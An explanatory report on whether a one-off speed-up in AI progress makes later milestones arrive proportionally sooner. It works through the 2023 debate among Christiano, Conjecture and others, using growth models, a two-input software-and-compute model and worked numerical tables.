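# Does faster AI progress now make later AI progress faster? The arguments and the evidence of the last decade

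## What is the disagreement about?

The pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on what researchers choose to work on and publish, how much companies choose to spend, and whether governments encourage the work or hold it back. Since at least 2023, people who study the risks of AI have disagreed about how speeding up or slowing down AI progress affects its later pace.

Suppose a discovery this week immediately makes AI systems as capable as they would otherwise have been a year from now. Suppose also that, before the discovery, a later milestone, perhaps a system that can run a months-long research project alone, was five years away. How far away is it now?

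On the simplest view, if the field skips a year of work, an advance that was five years away will arrive in four. Later work still comes in its usual order and at its usual speed, so the gain stays at one year. This report calls this view "bring-forward".

Other people would expect something like four and a half years. They think the discovery took AI past some easy improvements that researchers would have found soon anyway, so AI improves less in the following years than it otherwise would have, and half of the gain is lost by the time AI reaches the milestone. The clawback is the part of the gain lost to this slower progress.

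The opposite view is that progress has momentum. Better AI attracts money and talent and perhaps helps with the research, so the year gained grows into eighteen months, and the milestone might be only three and a half years away.

A single number separates these answers:

retained share = time gained at a later milestone ÷ time gained at first

The retained share is 12/12 = 1 under bring-forward, 6/12 = 0.5 in the clawback example and 18/12 = 1.5 in the momentum example. The clawback is 1 minus the retained share.

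The retained share is 0 in the limiting case where AI progress follows a trend that depends only on the date. The discovery puts AI a year ahead of the trend, the trend catches up over the next twelve months, and the five-year milestone still takes five years. This could happen if another group was certain to make the same discovery a year later and nobody built anything on it in the meantime.

The share can also change with distance, so a claim about it needs a milestone attached. These invented figures give the months gained on milestones at three distances, after a discovery worth twelve months:

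| View | Due in 2 years | Due in 5 years | Due in 8 years | Retained share at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 13 | 18 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Bring-forward | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Clawback | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Trend set by the date alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can measure the retained share directly, because we can't observe what would have happened without the discovery. Estimates have to come from models of how research works, the history of other technologies and AI's own record.

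### What AI progress is made from

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest input to count. It comes from the specialised chips on which AI models are trained and run. Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP, for floating-point operations), which is called the model's training compute. The other inputs are research staff, training data, money and ideas.

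Ideas matter partly because they let a company do more with the same chips. If a new method reaches the same test score with half the arithmetic, a company can do with its existing chips what would have taken twice as many before. Such improvements are called algorithmic progress, and their effect multiplies with growth in compute. A company with four times the chips and methods three times as efficient can train as if it had twelve times the chips and the old methods.

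Because these quantities grow by multiplication, people usually plot them on a logarithmic scale. If training compute starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, it reaches 2, 4 and 8 units after the first three years and 1,024 after ten. On an ordinary graph, the early years look flat and the last few take up nearly all the height. On a logarithmic graph, equal distances up the axis represent equal multiplications, so the rise from 1 to 2 is as tall as the rise from 512 to 1,024, and steady doubling makes a straight line. The scale also suits AI models because, as a rough rule, doubling a small model's training compute improves it about as much as doubling a large model's.

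A straight line on this graph makes it easy to measure a discovery in years of progress. If the trend is one doubling a year, a method that doubles training efficiency equals one year of progress.

The discovery in the example moves capability ahead by a year but does not by itself move the inputs. The chip factories under construction are no nearer to opening, and next year's graduates are still at university. People who expect clawback stress this gap between capability and inputs, while those who expect momentum think the inputs will increase in response by more than enough to close it.

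### Level, rate and date

Arguments about speeding up AI often mix up three quantities. The capability level is how much AI can do on a given date, shown by the height of the line on the logarithmic graph. The rate is how quickly that level rises, shown by the line's slope. The date is when AI reaches a chosen level, which is the horizontal position where the line reaches that height. The retained share compares dates, so it depends on horizontal distance.

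A one-off discovery raises the level, and the two sides disagree about whether it also changes the rate of later progress. If progress at each level is as fast as it would have been without the discovery, then on a graph of level against time the new line runs parallel to the old one, a fixed distance to the left, which is bring-forward. Under clawback the gap between the lines shrinks, and under momentum it grows.

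A lasting increase in effort is easy to mistake for momentum. Suppose companies hire enough researchers to make progress 10% faster permanently. A milestone five years away then arrives about five and a half months early, and one ten years away arrives about eleven months early. The time saved grows only because the companies keep paying for the extra effort. Momentum is the stronger claim that a temporary increase in effort keeps producing gains after it ends.

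For the same reason, a burst of fast progress after a breakthrough does not show that there is momentum. Progress might have sped up that year anyway, for instance because a large order of chips arrived. A lull also does not show that the gain from the breakthrough has been lost, because AI can improve slowly for some months after a jump and still be ahead of where it would have been without the jump.

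### Where the dispute began

The idea that speeding up AI progress now might slow it later was circulating before anyone argued about it at length. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay from a research group that studies the course of AI progress, lists it among the reasons people give for not slowing AI down: speeding up now "might force future progress to be correspondingly slower". Taken literally, "correspondingly" would mean that the later slowdown cancels the whole gain.

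Paul Christiano used a milder form of the idea to defend his own work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they rate highly. Christiano had worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 in the hope of making AI safer. Critics objected that it made AI more useful and profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. He replied, in part, that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, a gap between what AI could do with the inputs already available and what it actually did. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed the gap.

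Three weeks later Conjecture, a company that works on AI safety, published a rebuttal titled *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It granted that progress often follows an S-curve, steep at first and flat once a line of research runs out, but argued that on the steep part even a slight upward shift early on "can have large downstream consequences". A graph illustrated this with two rising curves. The one that started slightly higher reached the level of the first "lethal" AI much sooner.

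Conjecture also rejected the point about overhangs, arguing that closing one is no different from discovering new capabilities sooner. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A small group around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model, had known the technique for a few years before it spread, and Conjecture believed this delay had slowed progress "drastically".

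The argument continued in the comments on a forum copy of *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that the "small" early step in the graph was not small, since it equalled a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe. Another commenter suggested redrawing the graph on a logarithmic scale, where the size of the step would be easier to see. Christiano doubted the story about AI Dungeon. He thought that chain-of-thought prompting caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive. Conjecture answered that more impressive models attract attention and investment, and that the earlier the investment comes, the sooner its large effects follow. This is the closest the thread comes to a case for momentum. Conjecture gave the example of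 a discovery that draws in an extra $2 billion of investment, which at 20% a year would grow to about $12 billion in ten years. These figures don't show how much sooner AI would reach a given milestone.

Christiano's own, more general position there was that "faster AI progress now tends to lead to slower AI progress later". He called this a really strong bet, and thought it very plausible that if AI looked a year more advanced, the later milestones would arrive only half a year sooner.

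A researcher from AI Impacts shared the hunch but urged caution, and sketched some ways in which technologies might advance. In one, quality at any date scatters around a trend that depends only on time:

typical quality at time t = G₀ × e^(At)

Here G₀ is the starting level and A is the growth rate. In this model, an unusually good system today is due to chance. It does not change the forecast for later years, except by changing the estimate of the trend itself, so the retained share is 0. In another model, advances arrive at random times and each improves the technology by a random amount. A large advance then raises the level permanently, so later levels are reached sooner. In the model closest to the researcher's own best guess, advances come from a limited stock. Taking one early leaves fewer for later, so part of the gain is eventually lost.

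The AI Impacts group had compared the first two of these pictures with data on AI and other technologies. A large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which would favour bring-forward. But the evidence is weak, because the work was unpublished and used a small, probably incomplete data set without rigorous statistics. Most of the trends were also still close to exponential and had not yet begun to slow.

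Christiano returned to the subject in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (31 July 2023). ARC Evals, a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had asked him how much of its work it should make public, especially about language model agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. He wanted the team to share more. One objection was that if people learn sooner how capable AI is, they will invest sooner. Christiano agreed that they would, but replied that earlier investment makes it harder to scale up later and so slows later progress.

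In footnote 8, attached to that reply, he says he has come across the opposite claim, that because of "momentum" a speed-up now simply brings further speed-up later. He thinks the issue is not completely straightforward and that a proper treatment would take a longer digression. But he judges that analysis on paper and observation of AI over the previous ten years both point fairly strongly to slower progress later, and he adds that he has not really seen the alternative laid out. He does not name anyone who holds the momentum view or explain the analysis or the observations.

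Another footnote in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* limits the claim. If everything, including chips, staff and software, is sped up by one day, powerful AI must arrive exactly one day sooner. The clawback averaged over all forms of progress is therefore zero, and if it is positive for some inputs, it must be negative for others. So the retained share may differ between kinds of speed-up, and someone can believe in clawback for software without believing in it for chip factories.

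### What depends on the answer

Whether faster AI progress now speeds up later progress is a separate question from whether faster AI is desirable. In the 2023 thread, Christiano thought that further acceleration was by then probably harmful on balance, and Conjecture was more confident that it was. They disagreed about how harmful it was, in large part because they disagreed about how much of a speed-up now would persist later.

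Suppose someone wants time to prepare for powerful AI, and thinks that a year of preparation close to its arrival is worth v times a year now. A one-year speed-up today costs a year of cheap early time and gives back the clawback in valuable late time. With a retained share of r, the trade breaks even when

(1 − r) × v = 1

If r is 0.5, late years need to be worth twice as much as early ones, the example Christiano gave in the thread. If r is 0.9, they need to be worth ten times as much. If r is 1, no value of v is high enough, because no time is regained, and above 1 the speed-up reduces late time as well.

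If slowing down has the equal and opposite effect of speeding up, the same calculation applies to a pause. Halting progress for a year would delay a distant milestone by six months if the retained share is 0.5, and by eighteen months if it is 1.5. At 0.5, a pause is an ineffective way to gain time, but it also does less harm to people waiting for the benefits of AI, in medicine for example. At 1.5, both those who want more time and those waiting for the benefits have much more at stake.

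Decisions about publishing involve smaller amounts of time but come up far more often. A team that has measured what AI agents can do must weigh better-informed policy against the chance that its results help developers or excite investors. Around the time of Christiano's post, ARC Evals published an account of its tests on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of how it had built its agents. Christiano thought the team should eventually be considerably more open. Conjecture held that the case for deliberately advancing AI in the name of safety should be overwhelming. A disclosure that speeds up developers does less harm than it appears to at the time if the retained share is well below 1, and more if the share is above 1.

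## Does compounding by itself make an early gain grow?

AI progress seems to compound, much as savings do, so one might expect a small early gain to become a large one. Conjecture relied on this idea in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. In the caption to a graph of two rising curves, it attributed the large later effect to exponential growth.

Growth is exponential when capability rises at a rate proportional to its current level:

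dC/dt = kC

Suppose a field's capability level starts at 1 and doubles every year, reaching 2, 4, 8 and 16. If a discovery at the start doubles the level at once, the yearly levels become 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the lead over the original path grows from 1 unit to 16. But the field reaches every level, whether 4 or 4,000, exactly one year sooner, which is one doubling time, so the time gained does not grow.

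Rohin Shah made this point in the comments on Conjecture's post. He wrote that if capability follows dC/dt = kC, thinking about compounding adds nothing. You only need to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress, because everything later will arrive that much sooner. Another commenter noticed that the upper curve in Conjecture's graph was about twice as high as the lower one when it reached the "lethal" level. If both had the same doubling time, the "small" step at the start was a full doubling. At the same growth rate, a jump that brings a milestone from fifteen years away to ten must have equaled five years of progress when it happened.

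Conjecture replied that the graph was only an aid to intuition, and that people near the bottom of a curve can't easily see how big their step is. That may well be true, but it concerns the size of the first gain. If researchers think a discovery is worth a month when it is worth a year, they will underestimate how much sooner later milestones arrive, but the retained share can still be 1.

The same confusion affects Conjecture's example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion, which then grows at 20% a year. Suppose total investment in AI is $50 billion and also grows at 20%. The extra money is 4% of the total, which is about eleven weeks of growth. Ten years later both are about six times as large, so the extra money is still 4% of the total, or about eleven weeks of growth.

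### Growth faster than exponential

A third commenter agreed that the exponential case produced no extra gain, but thought a hyperbolic model might. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. People who expect AI to take over AI research often use such models, because better systems would then build their successors faster.

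The mathematics of this kind of growth is the subject of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. His general equation lets the speed of progress depend on the level in any way at all:

dC/dt = f(C)

If C increases at a rate f(C) = kC, it grows exponentially, and if f(C) = kC², it grows hyperbolically, becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord also identifies cases in between, such as f(C) = C × log(C), where C eventually grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every point in time.

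To find how long the field takes to climb from one level to another, Ord adds up the time for each small step, which is the size of the step divided by the speed at that level:

time from C₀ to C₁ = ∫ dC / f(C), taken from C₀ to C₁

The right-hand side does not depend on the calendar date, so the climb from level 2 to level 16 takes the same time whether it starts this year or next. A discovery that raises the field from C₀ to a higher level therefore saves the time that climb would have taken, and every later climb takes as long as before. The new path is the old path shifted earlier by the time saved, so the retained share is exactly 1 for any f(C) that stays positive.

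Suppose progress is hyperbolic and the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. A discovery at the start raises the level from 1 to 1⅓, which the field would otherwise have reached 12 months later.

| Level | Reached without the discovery | Reached with it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Month 24 | Month 12 | 12 months |
| 4 | Month 36 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| 8 | Month 42 | Month 30 | 12 months |
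| 16 | Month 45 | Month 33 | 12 months |

In month 33 the field with the discovery is at 16, while the field without it is at 3.2. The lead has grown from a third to a factor of five, but it is still twelve months in time. The wider gap matters a great deal for competition, and Ord warns that self-improving AI would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. But it isn't momentum in the sense used here, because no milestone arrives more than twelve months early.

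The same reasoning applies when progress gets harder. Suppose the next three improvements to a technology will take 6, 9 and 12 months, because researchers make the easy ones first. A discovery that supplies the first improvement immediately saves six months. The other two still take 9 and 12 months, so the field finishes six months early. Progress in the first six months after the discovery is slower than it would have been, because researchers are already working on the harder second improvement, but none of the gain is lost. Likewise, if the slope of an S-curve depends only on the level already reached, the field reaches the flat part earlier by exactly the time it gained at the start. Using up the easy ideas therefore does not by itself produce clawback.

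Evidence for an "intelligence explosion" therefore has less bearing on this dispute than one might expect. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their baseline model, better algorithms affect the pace of further algorithmic improvement in two ways. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if

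(direct effect) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

where each effect is an elasticity. Above 1 the percentage growth rate rises as algorithms improve, and below 1 it falls. But with the outside inputs fixed, the pace depends only on how good the algorithms already are, so the time-shift result applies on both sides of the line. A field in the middle of a self-sustaining acceleration would keep a one-month gain at one month, and so would a field that was fizzling out.

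Faster-than-exponential growth does make a difference when somebody else would have made the same discovery later. In the comments, Shah asked Conjecture why a discovery should have the same value now as later. Suppose it doubles the capability level whenever it comes, and another group would have made it after one ordinary doubling. Under exponential growth, the early discovery puts the field ahead only until the other group's date, when the two paths merge. Under the hyperbolic path in the table, doubling the level at the start saves 24 months, and the same discovery made one doubling later would have saved 12. The field permanently keeps the difference of 12 months, half the original gain, because it was growing faster in the meantime. Compounding therefore limits the loss, but the retained share stays below 1.

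### Inputs that grow on their own

The time-shift result depends on an assumption that AI clearly breaks, which is that nothing relevant depends on the date. Chip factories and university courses, for example, keep largely to their own timetables. To allow for this, let the speed of progress also depend on outside inputs, h(t), which grow at their own pace:

dC/dt = h(t) × f(C)

Getting from one level to another now takes a fixed amount of work, and h(t) is the amount of work the field does per month at date t. A discovery that gains a month at date t₀ saves the work of one month at the old pace, or h(t₀). At a later date t the field would get through that much work in less than a month, because its inputs have grown. For a small gain,

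retained share = h(t₀) / h(t)

If outside inputs double every year, they are four times as large after two years, so a month gained now is then worth about a week. This result doesn't depend on f(C), so it holds even if progress would be hyperbolic with fixed inputs. If the inputs shrink, for example because funding falls, the gain grows. Halving the inputs turns a one-month gain into two months, because the field would now need two months to do the work it skipped.

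Two imaginary fields show how hard it can be to tell which case applies. In the first, progress compounds, and capability doubles every year with a fixed number of researchers. In the second, every unit of capability takes the same amount of work, and the number of researchers doubles every year for outside reasons. Capability in both fields goes from 1 to 32 in five years, following the same straight line on a logarithmic graph. Now suppose that a discovery at the start raises the level in each field from 1 to 2.

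| Year | Either field without the discovery | Compounding field with it | Field with growing outside inputs, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 33 |

The discovery initially puts both fields a year ahead of where they would have been. The compounding field keeps that lead, but the other field's lead shrinks. It reaches level 4 five months early and level 32 only seventeen days early, because the extra unit soon becomes trivial compared with what the larger workforce adds.

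So a long straight line on a logarithmic graph, which people often take as a sign of compounding, is equally consistent with a field that keeps all of an early gain (a retained share of 1) and one that keeps almost none of it (a share close to 0). The second kind of field needs more and more research effort to keep growing at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1% better technology raises the pace of new discovery by well under 1%, so steady growth has required more and more research. Those industries look more like the second kind, but how much of an early gain they lost depends on whether the extra research effort came from outside the industry or from its own success.

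Economists often describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which Ord takes as a starting point for AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β is positive and measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If the number of researchers grows for outside reasons, then h(t) is δL^λ, and an early gain loses value as that number grows. For example, with λ at 0.5, quadrupling the researchers doubles the pace, so a month gained before the increase is worth about two weeks after it.

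If AI systems do the research, Ord replaces the number of researchers in the equation with computing power multiplied by A, where A now measures how efficiently AI uses that power. Efficiency depends on the level of the technology, so it becomes part of f, but computing power may still be an outside input. Ord holds computing power constant because he assumes it would grow much more slowly than efficiency during an intelligence explosion. Under that assumption, a gain of a month stays a month. If computing power instead kept doubling every year for reasons unrelated to AI's progress, an early gain would still lose value, even with no human researchers left.

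But compute also depends partly on AI. Companies buy more chips when AI sells well, and chip makers build factories to meet the demand they expect. If compute depended only on the current level of AI and adjusted at once, it would become part of f(C), and the retained share would return to 1. A gain can grow while inputs are growing only if a lead in one input raises another input by more than enough to offset the lead's own losses.

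### A model with two inputs

The toy model below is invented for illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. It has only the parts needed for momentum and clawback to appear together.

Let x be the efficiency of AI software and y the amount of compute, both counted in doublings. The effects of software and compute multiply, so on this logarithmic scale they add, and capability is x + y. Each input grows at g doublings a year when they are level. When one gets ahead, it slows down and the other speeds up:

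- software: dx/dt = g + b(y − x)
- compute: dy/dt = g + c(x − y)

The number b measures how strongly software progress depends on having enough compute. If b is 0.6 a year and software is one doubling ahead of compute, software gains 0.6 fewer doublings a year than usual, perhaps because researchers lack the chips to test their ideas. The number c measures how strongly compute responds to better software. If c is 0.2, the same lead adds 0.2 doublings a year to the growth of compute, perhaps because more useful AI brings in more money for chips.

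Suppose g is 1, so capability normally rises by two doublings a year, and researchers find a method worth two doublings of software efficiency, which puts the field a year ahead. Software is now ahead of compute, so it slows while compute speeds up, until the two are level again. With b at 0.6 and c at 0.2, software loses three times as much as compute gains. They are level when software has lost 1.5 of its 2 extra doublings and compute has gained 0.5. Each is then half a doubling ahead of where it would have been, so together they are one doubling ahead, which is worth six months.

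If a windfall of chips adds two doublings of compute instead, compute's lead then shrinks by 0.5 of a doubling while software gains 1.5, so each ends up 1.5 doublings ahead. The total lead grows from two doublings to three, or from a year to eighteen months.

The general result comes from a weighted average of the two inputs:

(cx + by) / (b + c)

The pulls between software and compute cancel in this average, so it always grows at g. A software gain of size s raises the average by cs/(b + c), and once the gap has closed, both inputs are ahead by that amount. Their sum is ahead by twice as much, compared with s at the start. So

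retained share of a software gain = 2c / (b + c)

retained share of a compute gain = 2b / (b + c)

| Gain made in | b = 3c: software depends more on compute | b = c: equal pulls | c = 3b: compute responds more to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Compute alone | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Software has momentum only if c is larger than b, meaning that compute responds to software more strongly than software responds to compute. Evidence that better AI attracts investment in chips shows only that c is above zero. If b is larger than c, part of the software gain still disappears.

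There are reasons to think neither number is zero. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in compute, which supports a positive b. They also describe an economic loop in which better AI raises output and the extra output finances more compute, which supports a positive c. Both numbers could change over time. For example, if AI companies came to need much larger experiments to test new ideas, b would rise, and a software discovery would keep less of its value.

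### Why clawback averages zero

In each column of the table, the shares for software and compute average 1. This is the rule in Christiano's July 2023 footnote that clawback averages zero across all inputs. It holds because moving everything forward by a day puts the world where it would have been tomorrow, so the separate gains must add up to one day.

The average has to be weighted by how much each input contributes to the first day's gain. In the toy model software and compute contribute half each. If software contributed three quarters and kept 0.8 of its gain, compute would have to keep 1.6 of its own:

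0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1

This holds for small gains in any model, as long as the list of inputs includes everything that affects the pace of progress. The list must cover factories under construction and students in training, as well as the chips and researchers already at work. Some of these inputs have no immediate effect. An extra class of students, for example, speeds up AI progress only once they graduate, so there is no first gain to divide the later gain by. In such cases it is safer to add up the days gained later from each input, which must still total one day.

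The rule doesn't determine which inputs have momentum. Christiano guessed that clawback was probably positive for all software progress and for investment specific to machine learning, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of compute. In the toy model, this guess means that b is larger than c. Anyone who thinks software has momentum has to believe that b is smaller than c, or name some other input whose gains shrink.

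The rule also limits what one can conclude from "AI progress" in general. A year of progress that came mostly from a new training method could look identical on a graph of capability to one that came mostly from a large order of chips, but the two could have opposite effects on progress in the following years.

### Delays, limits and thresholds

The toy model assumes that compute begins to respond on the day of a software discovery, but companies first have to raise money, order chips and build data centres. Suppose b and c are both 0.4 a year, but compute responds to a software lead only after two years. During those two years, software progress slows for lack of chips and no extra compute offsets the slowdown, so the retained share falls to about 45%. Then the new chips start to arrive and the share climbs back to 100%. A fixed delay doesn't change the final share in this model, provided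 the two inputs stabilise again. But someone who measured the effect after two years would find a large loss that later disappeared.

Ord stresses a related delay he calls the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. If the generation time is fixed, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvement in each generation. The value of a discovery then also depends on when it comes, because a method that researchers find just after a long training run has begun may have to wait for the next one.

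If chip factories are running at full capacity, compute can't grow in response to better software, so c is effectively zero and the gain from a software discovery keeps shrinking until new factories open. At the other extreme, if b were zero, compute would eventually match every extra doubling of software and the retained share would be 2. That maximum depends on the model having only two inputs, since with more, a gain in one could raise several others. Ord also expects any very fast growth to reach a ceiling eventually, and the toy model's steady growth rate would no longer apply near it.

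Thresholds make the effect of a single discovery erratic. Suppose a government decides every New Year's Day whether AI is good enough to justify a large new programme, and a discovery gets AI to the required level a day sooner. On most dates the extra day changes nothing, but if it means AI reaches that level just before the decision instead of just after, the programme starts a year earlier. If every date is equally likely, the discovery has a 1 in 365 chance of bringing the programme forward by 365 days, which is an average gain of one day. One discovery can therefore look hugely important and another worthless, even though the initial one-day gain doesn't grow on average.

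This would be different if the discovery caused something that would otherwise never have happened. In the comments on its post, Conjecture argued that Christiano treated the present approach to AI as too inevitable. It believed the success of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 led the field to settle on training ever larger general systems, and that without them researchers might have kept combining smaller, specialised ones. If so, those models changed the field's direction as well as moving it forward. The time they gained then depends on how fast progress would have been on the other path, which can't be calculated from an equation for the path the field took.

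## Why might faster progress now mean slower progress later?

A gain from faster AI progress shrinks later only if something else that AI needs doesn't also become available sooner. Using up the easy ideas early doesn't shrink the gain by itself, because the harder work that follows also starts early.

The argument that faster progress now means slower progress later combines several claims. Some parts of AI research have had little attention, so easy improvements remain there. Money and researchers would soon have reached those parts anyway. Chips, factories, training and products take calendar time. And spending can rise from millions of dollars to billions only once. Christiano made all of these claims in some form in 2023, though he scattered them over several posts and comments and mostly gave examples.

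### Easy improvements that others would have found

In July 2023 Christiano applied the argument to language model agents. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, he reasoned, and good agents mattered a lot to what AI could do, then a small extra investment could bring a large improvement. He compared this neglect to "dry tinder". He argued that once agents looked profitable, investment would rise quickly and researchers would soon find the easy improvements. Companies adapting AI to particular industries would also produce some of the same gains. Finding these improvements early would mostly save those researchers and companies some effort later.

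Early work saves less time later if many more people were going to join the field anyway. Suppose ten people work on agents today, and in three years a hundred will, who together make progress ten times as fast. A month of progress made today then saves the larger group only three days.

But a hundred researchers may be less than ten times as fast as ten, because they may duplicate one another's work. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argues that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. If the pace rises with the square root of the team's size, the hundred work about three times as fast as the ten, so a month of earlier work by the ten saves the hundred nine or ten days. Christiano allowed for this when he wrote that progress on agents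 depended partly on "serial time", the time that passes while one step waits for another.

He also had some evidence that people would have worked on agents anyway. It seemed that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and AutoGPT, a program that tries to pursue a goal by itself, had become popular before they worked well, and that several groups had explored such tools independently. But if people were interested that early, perhaps agents were not very neglected and there were fewer easy gains left to use up.

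Clawback also depends on what attracts investors. If they turn to agents because the underlying language models have improved, early work on agents doesn't change when they invest, and clawback follows. If they invest because they have seen an impressive agent, early work brings them in sooner. One reader of Christiano's post made the related point that the more people work on agents now, the better they will be at building agents from later, more powerful models.

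Conjecture objected that closing an overhang is no different from adding a capability. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Shah replied that Christiano had never treated them as different. Christiano's point was that discovering a capability early has a good effect as well as a bad one, because it removes a gap that would otherwise close later. Shah's reply works on timing, since a method can be new and still have been due to appear in two years. Conjecture's objection is more useful against people who cite an overhang to justify a particular project. The size of the overhang depends on what everyone else would have done, and people who want to publish a method have a reason to believe it was coming soon anyway.

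### Chips, factories and people

In Christiano's example of a hardware limit, AI companies buy all the available graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips they use to train most models. This gives them an immediate boost, because they can train bigger models the next year. For another boost, they have to wait for TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to make more GPUs, which is much slower. The boost after that requires new chip factories, or fabs, and is slower still.

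An invented example shows how the early gain disappears. AI companies start with a quarter of the world's suitable chips. The world's stock doubles every year, and the companies' share would normally double every two years until they had every chip. If they buy the rest at once, their compute quadruples, but after that it can grow only as fast as the world's stock. Four years later, they have the same compute as they would have had without the early purchase.

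| Year | Compute without the purchase | Compute with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 23 | 32 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 |

The purchase brings the companies to 4 units sixteen months early and to 16 units eight months early, but they reach 64 units no sooner than they would have without it. The retained share falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, because the factories work at the same rate in both columns. In reality, a rush to buy GPUs would raise prices and encourage manufacturers to expand. The companies might also learn something of lasting value from the models they trained early. Either effect would preserve part of the gain.

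The example is consistent with Christiano's guess that clawback is negative for compute, meaning that early gains in compute grow. Buying GPUs only moves existing chips from one owner to another, and he counted such spending as investment in machine learning. His guess about compute applies to advances such as a new fab or a better chip design, which increase the world's total computing power and so give AI researchers and investors more to work with.

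In the February thread on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano listed other inputs to AI progress: gradual growth in investment, people training to enter the field, other kinds of AI research, and product building. He accepted that more impressive AI would speed all of these up, but thought it obvious that if AI looked a year more advanced, they would move forward by less than a year, since they also take time.

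But a delay alone doesn't make the loss permanent. If an impressive chatbot appears a year early, the students it attracts to the field may also graduate a year early. The loss lasts only if the other inputs move forward by less than a year even after they have had time to respond, and Christiano offered no figures for how far they would move.

Lead times do help explain why he expected later slowdowns to offset some kinds of progress more than others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is fairly obvious and needs little preparation, so developers who had neglected it could catch up quickly. In January 2023 he estimated that effects like this would cancel most of the time gained by avoiding the method. A country that had not built chip factories would take much longer to catch up.

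### Spending that can rise only once

Raising an AI project's budget from $1 million to $1 billion is a thousandfold increase. Another would take it to $1 trillion, about 1% of what the world produces in a year. If companies make the first increase early, they have less room to raise spending later and depend more on cheaper chips and better methods.

Christiano imagined two histories in which AI advanced much earlier. In one, from the February thread, people build GPT-3 in 2010 instead of 2020. He guessed that AI would then have reached its early 2023 level in about 2018. Growth would have been slower by that point, because researchers would already have found the easy improvements and moved on to bigger training runs. The lead shrinks from ten years to five, a retained share of 0.5.

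In this example, getting from GPT-3 to the AI of early 2023 would have taken eight years, when it actually took less than three. If progress had stayed that much slower, the remaining five-year lead would have disappeared by about the end of 2025. So someone who accepts the example's share of 0.5 for one milestone could reasonably expect a share close to 0 for a milestone only a few years later.

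In the other history, humanity trains GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and more, but worse, computers. Christiano thought that increasing spending further would then have been prohibitively difficult, and that improving the methods would have taken a lot of labour. AI would already have been using a much larger fraction of the world's hardware, leaving less to run extra copies. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would plausibly have gone several times more slowly.

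In both histories, money and researchers arrive earlier while chips stay roughly on schedule, so the compute shortage that causes the later slowdown is built in from the start. Neither history includes much about how the chip industry would have responded, in the ten years after 2012, to GPT-4's success. Christiano believed the world would have used the extra time to prepare. A commenter doubted this, because greater awareness of AI's risks has arguably led some people to develop AI faster.

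### How large is the effect?

Christiano put numbers on some of these effects.

| What speeds up | Time given back later | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Language model agents | Half a day per day gained; anything from 0 to 0.9 seemed reasonable | 0.5; between 1 and 0.1 |
| How good AI looks at present | Half a year per year gained | 0.5 |
| Software, and investment specific to machine learning | Probably above 0 | Probably below 1 |
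| Quantity and quality of compute | Well below 0 | Well above 1 |
| Everything at once | 0 | 1 |

He introduced the figure for agents with "If I had to guess", and his range runs from keeping the whole gain to losing nine tenths of it. He expected clawback to be largest in areas with little investment, because those areas can expand most easily later. Only the last row follows logically, from the rule that clawback averages zero. He published no calculation for the other rows. He used one half for agents, for AI in general and, by implication, in the story about GPT-3 in 2010. All three figures are his own judgement, so they don't confirm one another.

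### Altman's argument for starting early

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a related argument in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought it safest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to come soon and for far more powerful systems to follow it gradually, which is called a slow takeoff. He argued that an early start would make a slow takeoff more likely, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

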